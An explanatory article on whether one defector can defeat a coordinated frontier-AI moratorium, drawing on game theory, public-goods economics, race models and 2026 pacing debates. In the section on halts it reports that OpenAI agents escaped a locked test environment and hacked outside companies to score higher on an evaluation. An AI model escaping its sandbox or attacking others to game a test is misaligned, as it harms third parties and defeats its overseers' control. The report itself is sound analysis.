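# Can a single bad actor defeat a coordinated moratorium on frontier AI?

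## What would a moratorium forbid, and what would count as defeating it?

A moratorium on frontier AI would be an agreed halt to training AI models above a stated level, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of training stronger ones. Calls for such a halt go back at least to 2023, and they have always met the objection that a halt binds only those who observe it, so a single state, company or group that carries on would make everyone else's restraint useless. This objection contains several claims, which differ in who defects and what the others lose.

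### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values called parameters. Developers set these values through training. They feed the network enormous amounts of text and code, have it predict what comes next, and adjust the parameters after each error. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and training reinforces whatever earns a good score. The finished parameters fit in a file, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and build on.

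Developing frontier AI takes compute, algorithms, data and staff, and a moratorium could in principle limit any of these. Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and the calculations done on them. A common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the compute that one Nvidia H100 chip provides. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips for weeks or months, in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Algorithms are the design of the network and the methods for training it. They are ideas that spread through published papers and through researchers who change jobs, so a ban on them would be hard to enforce. Much of the data comes from the public internet. A government could forbid researchers to work on certain projects, but it would struggle to tell forbidden research from permitted research by looking at where people work.

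That leaves compute as the easiest thing to limit, and the United States already restricts it because of its rivalry with China. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Washington limits China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, such as Nvidia's H200. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department added rules on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

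People who want a limit on AI development disagree about how to state it. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours a cap on the compute used for AI research and development. Inspectors can check compute by counting chips and measuring power, but better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, so a cap becomes less strict over time unless it is lowered. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, would rather tie the rules to what a model can do. Under the checkpoint scheme described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, a model that reached a defined capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or go into use. Capability rules address the danger more directly, but they depend on testing the model, and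 a developer working in secret would not submit one.

A moratorium would have to cover research as well as large training runs. In a model Lifland reports, a company that delays one such run by six weeks but continues its research delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, a figure the group thinks is slightly too low.

### Halting and pacing

Most of the industry leaders who spoke of slowing down in 2026 called for "pacing" rather than a moratorium. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirm that they have. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a speed limit instead.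 A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

Some critics consider this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares it to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course is to stop the car.

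The difference between slowing and stopping matters to the objection about defectors, because a developer that has slowed loses less ground to a cheat than one that has stopped. In a passage quoted in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Amodei argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and could greatly improve safety. He ranks possible agreements between rival governments from most to least feasible: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; shared testing before release; a speed limit on self-improving models; and a full pause. The objection is therefore strongest against a moratorium, and an answer that works for a slowdown may not work for a halt.

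Halts also differ in whether they cover one company, all the companies in a country, a coalition, or the whole world. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the episode forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The second step of Amodei's September plan involves a coalition, in which companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' support, though the limits he has in mind are on pace. When one company halts alone, its rivals break no promise by carrying on, but a worldwide halt leaves no outsiders, so its success depends on whether the members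 keep their word.

### Defectors and defeats

A party to a moratorium is a state or company that has accepted it, and a defector is any actor that carries on with the forbidden work. Some defectors are non-parties, which never accepted the moratorium, so the parties can see them from the start and plan around them. Others are parties that cheat by claiming to comply while running a covert project, meaning a forbidden AI programme on undeclared chips. Secrecy protects such a project but limits its size, because a large data centre is hard to hide. A party can also leave openly, which warns the others, but it keeps all the chips and staff it had been using for permitted work.

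In the plainest sense, a defector defeats a moratorium by building the forbidden system. A moratorium can also fail if the other parties discover or merely suspect a breach and resume training, whether or not the defector was making progress. And it can fail before it begins if governments never sign because they expect somebody to defect.

There are three kinds of defector and three kinds of defeat, so the claim that one bad actor can defeat a moratorium is nine claims, and some can be true while others are false. A small covert project might have no hope of building the system but still drive the other parties out of the pact if it is exposed. A powerful non-party can keep a pact from forming without training anything. A poor non-party may be unable to build the system or block a pact, in which case the others can ignore it.

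### The pact as a game

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain why a party would break a pact it wanted. The table shows the payoffs for two states, A and B, each of which can keep the pact or break it. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one state, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and only the order of the numbers matters.

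| | B keeps the pact | B breaks the pact |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the pact | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A breaks the pact | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

An actor's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what the other does. If B keeps the pact, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks the pact, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. Breaking is A's best reply in both cases, and by symmetry it is also B's. In a stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, every actor's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. The only one in this table is for both to break the pact and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both kept it. A game with payoffs in this order is a prisoner's dilemma.

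Exchanging the 3s and the 4s makes holding back together the best outcome for each state, and racing ahead alone the second best. If B keeps the pact, A does best to keep it (4 against 3). If B breaks it, A still does best to break it (2 against 1). Both keeping the pact and both breaking it are now stable outcomes, and which one comes about depends on what each side expects of the other. This is a trust game, also called a stag hunt. Fear that the other side will break the pact is enough to make a state break it, even without the temptation to race ahead alone that drives defection in a prisoner's dilemma.

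### The debate in 2026

No moratorium existed in 2026, so the public argument was almost entirely about whether the prospect of a defector ruled out an agreement.

It gathered force on July 28, when employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. As Nolan (2026) stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories want the ability to slow down if that becomes necessary; they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to a government because, they said, each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".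 The letter does not establish that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, which is how the Axios headline from the same week described their position. Companies would also be reluctant to slow down alone in a trust game, where the best reply to a rival who races is also to race.

In his September essay, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. He wrote that he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the OpenAI incident suggested to him that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. He argued that slowing down enough to gain even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

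Amodei's competitors agreed with him, at least in public. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for independent evaluators, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward". Some critics suspected self-interest, and TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* reports the charge that such rules would secure Anthropic's lead and hold back smaller firms. The Times of Israel reported that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few powerful labs in one country setting the limits for everyone.

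The day after the essay appeared, CBS broadcast an interview in which Amodei was less sure about the international side. Asked whether the United States should slow down if China would not, he answered, "This is the toughest dilemma." According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he opposed a complete ban partly because other countries, including authoritarian ones, would build the technology anyway. He wanted to try for a joint speed limit but did not know whether one was possible, given the military advantage of pulling ahead. In the table's terms, he worried that whoever breaks the pact alone gets the 4.

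Politicians in Washington drew a firmer conclusion from the same worry. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the companies should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead. Their position is coherent if American safety depends largely on a lead over China and if China would use a pause to close the gap. As reported, neither man addressed what would happen if China stopped too.

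Chinese commentators saw a common purpose behind both American positions. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) collected their views for the state-run newspaper Global Times. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said American firms were calling for deceleration because Chinese models had improved so fast, and predicted that none would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma is accusing the firms of having the preferences of players in a prisoner's dilemma. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what they would do to others, which is closer to the trust game. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, criticised fear-mongering and confrontation and called for open and inclusive AI development.

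The suspicion has some basis in Amodei's own writing. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead, and his plan combines safety talks with China and continued controls on chip exports. His proposal and his warnings about the technology could still be right even if the proposal favours him. But a government that sees the offer as a way of keeping it in second place has a reason to stay out, even if it has no wish to cheat.

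Others thought the order should be reversed, with a halt first and talks afterward. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international deal. Development would resume only if China proved determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This position reflects a disagreement with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei hopes to do a great deal with a year or two, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so China's participation is probably indispensable. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

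### Talks between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in late September, the White House announced a regular US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Some compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) Bessent, who had wanted to stay ahead of China, also worked on the channel in the meetings before the summit.

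Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times reported that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. According to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. The next day, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

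None of these announcements limits what either country may train. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). Trump and Xi expect to meet next at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

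## Does restraint need everyone to take part?

If the talks between Washington and Beijing ever led to a moratorium, many other states and companies would still be outside it. Whether they could defeat it depends on what kind of good, in the economist's sense, the moratorium provides. Economists distinguished the main kinds decades ago, with lighthouses, whales and vaccines in mind.

### Why groups fail to act on a shared interest

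If a moratorium made the world safer, that safety would be a public good, meaning that no one could be excluded from it and one country's benefit would not reduce another's. Even countries that refused to join would be safer. Each government therefore has a reason to free-ride, letting others make the sacrifice while sharing in the result.

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that large groups usually will not act on a common interest, even when every member wants the same thing and agrees how to get it. One member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the result, and the member enjoys the result either way. Olson thought that only coercion, or a separate reward for those who contribute, could overcome this. A state can coerce its people by taxing them, but there is no world government to do the same to states. The economist Scott Barrett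 explained in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that any arrangement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that keeping it must serve each party's own interests.

Small groups are better at providing shared goods. Suppose a good costs 30 and is worth 100 to the group as a whole. If one member receives 40 of that 100, it gains even by paying the whole cost, and the others get the good for free. If ten equal members receive 10 each, none of them will pay alone. In general, a member will provide the good by itself if F > C/V, where F is its share of the group's gain, C is the cost and V is the total gain (0.4 > 0.3 in the first example). In intermediate groups, no member would pay the whole cost, but each would notice if another stopped paying. Olson could not say in general what would happen in such groups. The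 few states that might build frontier AI look like an intermediate group.

However, a rich state cannot abstain on behalf of others the way it can build a lighthouse for everyone. If the United States stopped its own training, that would not stop China's.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

How much one refusal matters depends on how the actors' contributions combine. Economists had generally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed how the theory changes if they combine in other ways. Under the summation rule, the amount of the good that everyone gets is the total of the contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, just as a sea wall protects a town only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution.

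Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods in much the same way. For greenhouse gas cuts, the total matters, and Anomaly (2009), in a review of the same title, points out that Monaco emits too little to affect the climate. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot task, because one country with the right missiles would protect the whole planet. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link task, because a single country where the virus still circulates can reinfect the rest. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods suggested that the world may have eradicated smallpox only because of a break in Sudan's civil war.

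Hirshleifer found that free-riding is less of a problem for weakest-link goods than for other public goods. Under the summation rule, a member that contributes less still benefits from what the others provide, but under the weakest-link rule, its shortfall reduces its own benefit. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported this, with the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. Any one actor can spoil a weakest-link good, but each has a strong selfish reason not to. If every actor would gain more from the good than it gives up by contributing, the actors are playing a trust game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

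### Which kind of good is a halt?

Building a dangerous AI system is a best-shot task, since one successful project is enough to create it. Preventing it is therefore a weakest-link task, in which the least restrained actor determines how safe everyone is. Let yᵢ measure actor i's progress, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the finished system). The danger is the largest yᵢ, and the world's safety is 1 minus that, which equals the smallest of the values 1 − yᵢ.

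This reasoning assumes that one success harms everybody. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an article accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the assumption in its most extreme form. It argues that nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence, so whoever built one would die along with everyone else. If so, any government that understood the danger would keep to a ban out of self-interest, as Hirshleifer's theory predicts. But this depends on what governments believe. The article concedes that a state might take the gamble if it believed it had a 95% chance of gaining great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone, so it calls for strict monitoring, backed by military force if necessary.

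Other harms from AI, such as fraud, cyberattacks and job losses, probably grow with the number of strong models and how widely people use them. If most developers held back, much of this harm would not happen, even if one small developer defected. The summation rule, under which a defector matters in proportion to its size, fits these harms better. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, analyses an intermediate case, "weaker-link" goods, for which the low contributions matter most but the very lowest does not determine the outcome alone.

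A powerful AI system might also obey its builder, who would then gain at everyone else's expense. Olson examined a similar situation in cartels, where firms agree to produce less to raise the price. A firm that stays out can sell more at the higher price, and whatever it gains, the members lose. One holdout can wreck the agreement or demand most of the profit for joining. But Olson added that if the outsider's costs rise steeply as it expands, it cannot take the whole market, and the cartel may survive. A defector that cannot get more chips faces much the same limit.

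Barrett covers "agreeing what states ought not to do" in a separate chapter from weakest links. The book also treats international bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods. Anomaly objects that it is unclear how many people have an informed opinion on these technologies, and that the idea of a public good works best for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. The objection also applies to AI. A government that expects frontier AI to do far more good than harm is not free-riding when it refuses to stop, because it does not want the moratorium that the others are offering.

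### The most optimistic actor decides

Governments and companies can disagree in good faith about the danger, and if many of them can act alone, that disagreement is enough to break a halt. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits outweigh the harms and releases the particles, so the planet cools. They also cite a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm.

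In their model, a project has a true value to the world that nobody knows. Each actor estimates the value with some random error and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. Suppose the project is in fact harmful, and let p be the chance that any one actor wrongly thinks it beneficial. Each actor then holds back with probability 1 − p. If N actors judge independently, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

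1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 5%, this comes to 5% for one actor, about 23% for five (1 − 0.95⁵) and about 92% for fifty (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Each of the fifty is as careful as the single actor, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, and the highest of fifty estimates tends to be further from the truth than the highest of five. Nobody in the model is selfish or reckless, so the "bad actor" who breaks a moratorium may well mean to do good.

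The chance of a breach depends heavily on whether the actors judge independently. AI developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and see many of the same test results, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. If all fifty always reached the same verdict, the chance of a breach would be 5%, as it is for a single actor, but any breach would involve all fifty at once. As an intermediate case, suppose that half the time everyone adopts one shared verdict, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the other half of the time they judge separately.

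| Actors able to go ahead | Always judge separately | Share a verdict half the time | Always share a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 49% | 5% |

Shared judgement lowers the risk, but with fifty actors it remains high unless they agree nearly all the time. The 5% is only an illustration, and the chance of misjudging will differ between actors. If four out of five actors each had a 1% chance of misjudging and the fifth had a 50% chance, the risk of a breach would be 52%, almost all of it due to the fifth.

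Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position be slower to act than their own judgement suggests. An actor that is alone in favour should ask why nobody else has gone ahead. Better still, the actors could take a majority vote, so that the outcome depends on the middle estimate rather than the highest. A moratorium could work in a similar way by replacing each party's own judgement with a joint one, but only for parties that accept it. Bostrom and colleagues mention a country that wants a vote on a climate project but intends to proceed whatever the result.

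*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that the historical record does not support so much conformity. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded part of this. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, most of Ellsberg's colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been too conformist for other reasons. The objection gives little support to someone who wants to break an AI moratorium, because the formula gives the chance of a breach when the project is harmful. If frontier AI is on balance beneficial, the moratorium itself is a mistake, and its critics should argue that directly.

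### Only capable actors count

N is the number of actors that could carry out the project, which is much smaller than the number that might want to. More than 190 countries could refuse to sign a moratorium, but only those with a large stock of chips count towards N. If only five actors are capable, the risk in the example is 23%, even if every other government would like to defect. The weak links in the fight against polio are often poor or war-torn states, whereas for AI they are among the richest and most technically advanced.

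Even if a halt is a weakest-link good, that does not mean any defector can defeat it. But a country that cannot build the system can still help others do so, for instance by letting a foreign company put a data centre on its territory. Bostrom and colleagues note that if everyone obeys national law, the same problem arises between nations, because the nation that views a project most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

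An actor that goes ahead may also fail. Austin only had to release the rabbits, but an AI developer needs time to train a model, and the others may find and stop the project before it finishes. If q is the chance that a defector finishes before being stopped, the chance that somebody builds the system is 1 − (1 − pq)^N. With p at 5% and q at 10%, that is about 2.5% for five actors and 22% for fifty. Better detection and faster responses reduce q, so they can make up for a fairly large number of possible defectors.

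### The smallest coalition that gains

A pact may not need even all the capable actors to join. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1973) extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players and defined k as the size of the smallest group whose members do better by restraining themselves than they would if nobody did. Outsiders free-ride and do better still. If k equals the number of players, a pact is worth signing only if everyone joins. If k is smaller, a pact with at least k members still benefits them, though they may resent the outsiders.

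In one of Schelling's examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. Suppose 100 owners have a ship each, and 90 of them agree to sail only a third of the time. They have 30 ships out at once, the ten outsiders add another ten, and the harbour stays clear. With 120 owners, a third of the ships is already 40, so every owner has to join and one refusal clogs the harbour. In whaling, the number of boats outside the agreement matters more than the number inside, because if enough outsiders hunt without limit, the rest gain nothing by holding back.

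For an AI moratorium, k depends on the harm its members fear. If one success anywhere would be fatal to everyone, and the members can neither stop nor outlast the outsiders, k includes every actor able to succeed. If the harm grows with the total amount of development, a coalition that controls most of the world's compute could gain even if a few small developers carried on. Schelling's model treats all players as alike, although a player with twice the influence can count as two. AI developers differ far more in influence, so a pact between the United States and China would restrain more development than a pact of fifty states without large data centres.

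A coalition can collapse even if it is worth joining. In a prisoner's dilemma, members leave unless something makes them stay, but in a trust game they choose to stay as long as enough others do. Kalai (2020), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, measures the strength of a stable outcome by the number of defectors it can withstand, and *Beyond Dominance and Nash* calculates a similar measure by subtracting the critical mass from the number of players. Suppose six states would each prefer to keep a pact as long as at least three of the other five keep it. The pact can then survive two defectors, because each of the remaining four states still has three others keeping it. If each state instead requires all five others to comply, a single defector ends the pact.

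The wording of a treaty can create the same weakness. If a moratorium takes effect only after every capable state has ratified it, each of them has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse then works in reverse, because the state with the most pessimistic view of the treaty decides the outcome. If each of five states had an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a good treaty was harmful, the treaty would fail about 23% of the time. A state that saw the treaty's merits could also demand concessions by threatening to stay out, like the holdout in Olson's cartel. Letting the treaty start with fewer members removes the veto, but those members then have to decide how much development outside the treaty they can tolerate.

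## When does it pay to break a moratorium?

A capable state that joins a moratorium must keep deciding whether to stay in it. Leaving might bring it a large gain or a catastrophe, and it cannot be sure what its rivals are doing. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this choice, most of them about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at nearly all mental work, or to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. In nearly all the models that allow a pause, a state with little fear of catastrophe races. These models differ on whether one such state gives all the others a reason to race too.

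### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI, with no moratorium. Each team picks a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

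Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. If μ is large, skill decides the race; if it is small, a weak team can win by cutting corners. Suppose n teams compete and none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster, at an average cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

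s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
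|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that sees a rival close behind skimps on safety to stay ahead. More teams usually make it more dangerous too. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats many others. With μ at 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

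Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome of a race between two states, and call the race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, this knowledge makes the race safer than if each state knows only its own capability, unless the race is highly decisive. Inspectors checking a moratorium would probably reveal how close the parties were. That should usually help, but it could do harm in the kind of race that people fear most with AI, where a lead of a few months decides the winner.

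Not knowing how much progress a rival has made can also be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

In both models, every team competes. If states can also pause, the question is whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game.

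*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues against racing and sets out the case for it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. Given these beliefs, the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, cites two writers who hold roughly this view. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that any arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because the incentive to break out and race ahead is too great. Hunter Ash rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, which lets each side keep the means to retaliate. But if a superintelligence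 is as dangerous as the worriers believe, building it is the same act as "firing" it, and a state that held back could not retaliate. Ash concluded that the logic of deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They point out that a system able to overpower a great power's armed forces would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. The system would give its owner a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when control would be hardest. Rivals who saw it coming would have a reason to attack before it was ready, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. Well-informed states that care most about survival would therefore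 be in a trust game, in which each would prefer that nobody built superintelligence and would race only if it expected others to.

A state that fears losing control of its own superintelligence can still break a pact. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if something, such as reliable inspections, lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%.

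How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on how tempting it is to race alone and on how badly a lone pauser fares, which was Ash's concern. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state needs less confidence when the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing is wider, so verification could be far from perfect, but this is not quite right. Suppose each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone pauser gets 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will. If the lone racer gets 9.9 instead, a state needs to be 91% sure, though the gap between 10 and 1 has not changed.

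The forum post calculates when one game turns into the other. Let q be the chance that a builder loses control, W the value of winning and D the cost of doom, with a score of 0 if nobody builds. Against a rival that holds back, building pays if (1 − q)W > qD, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game at

q = W/(W + D).

If doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, the break-even probability of doom is 50%, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10% if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

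*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result despite its title. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme. If they choose alike, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. Being first is worth A and being second is worth B, so accelerating alone gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, the shared cost of a risky AGI, and in a trust game if it is less. If x is 0.2 and A exceeds B by 10, the dividing line is a cost of 3. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also found that existential risk that builds up over time could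 create conditions for cooperation.

So the dispute is largely about how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be. But both the forum post and Abraham and colleagues assume that once one side races, a second racer adds no danger. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates. In the forum post, only the winner's AI can cause doom. If a second racer adds no danger, a state whose rival is already racing has nothing to lose by joining in, however much it fears catastrophe, so a single defector would end any pact.

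### Four possible worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for states that keep holding back while a rival races. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leading state and the one behind;
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 to 1, where a state that loses safely gets 1 − W;
- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
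- technological uncertainty σ, which determines how much luck matters.

Each state either pauses, which is completely safe, or races, which brings a 15% risk of catastrophe if that state wins. The four variables determine which of four "worlds" the two states end up in.

| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
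| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

For equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, their formulas give the Trust world when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below that range both race, and above it both pause. Doubling σ lowers the range to between 0.8 and 2.2. Luck then matters more, so a state that pauses while its rival races wins 32% of the time instead of 18%, and it loses less by pausing.

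The Subversion world matters most for the objection about defectors, because there the leader holds back even though it knows the laggard is racing. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard races, but the leader pauses because it still has a 62% chance of winning and prefers not to add to the danger. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of unequal rivals, suggests that a very hostile laggard close behind the leader may gamble on a risky technology, while a weak or only moderately hostile one does not use it unless it has caught up.

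The 15% is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues note that typical forecasts of the risk of human extinction are around 5%. But in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster on that scale, and in an older survey the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. In their formulas, the same number also sets how much speed a racer gains by neglecting safety. Replacing 15% with 5% narrows the Trust range considerably, from 1.6–8.9 to 2.9–5.2.

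A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, so its policy is also milder than a halt and closer to the careful pacing that Amodei proposed. If a state that truly stopped had no chance of winning against a racer, its restraint would not affect the risk, because the risk in this model depends only on the winner's safety. No value of C would then be high enough to keep that state from joining the race.

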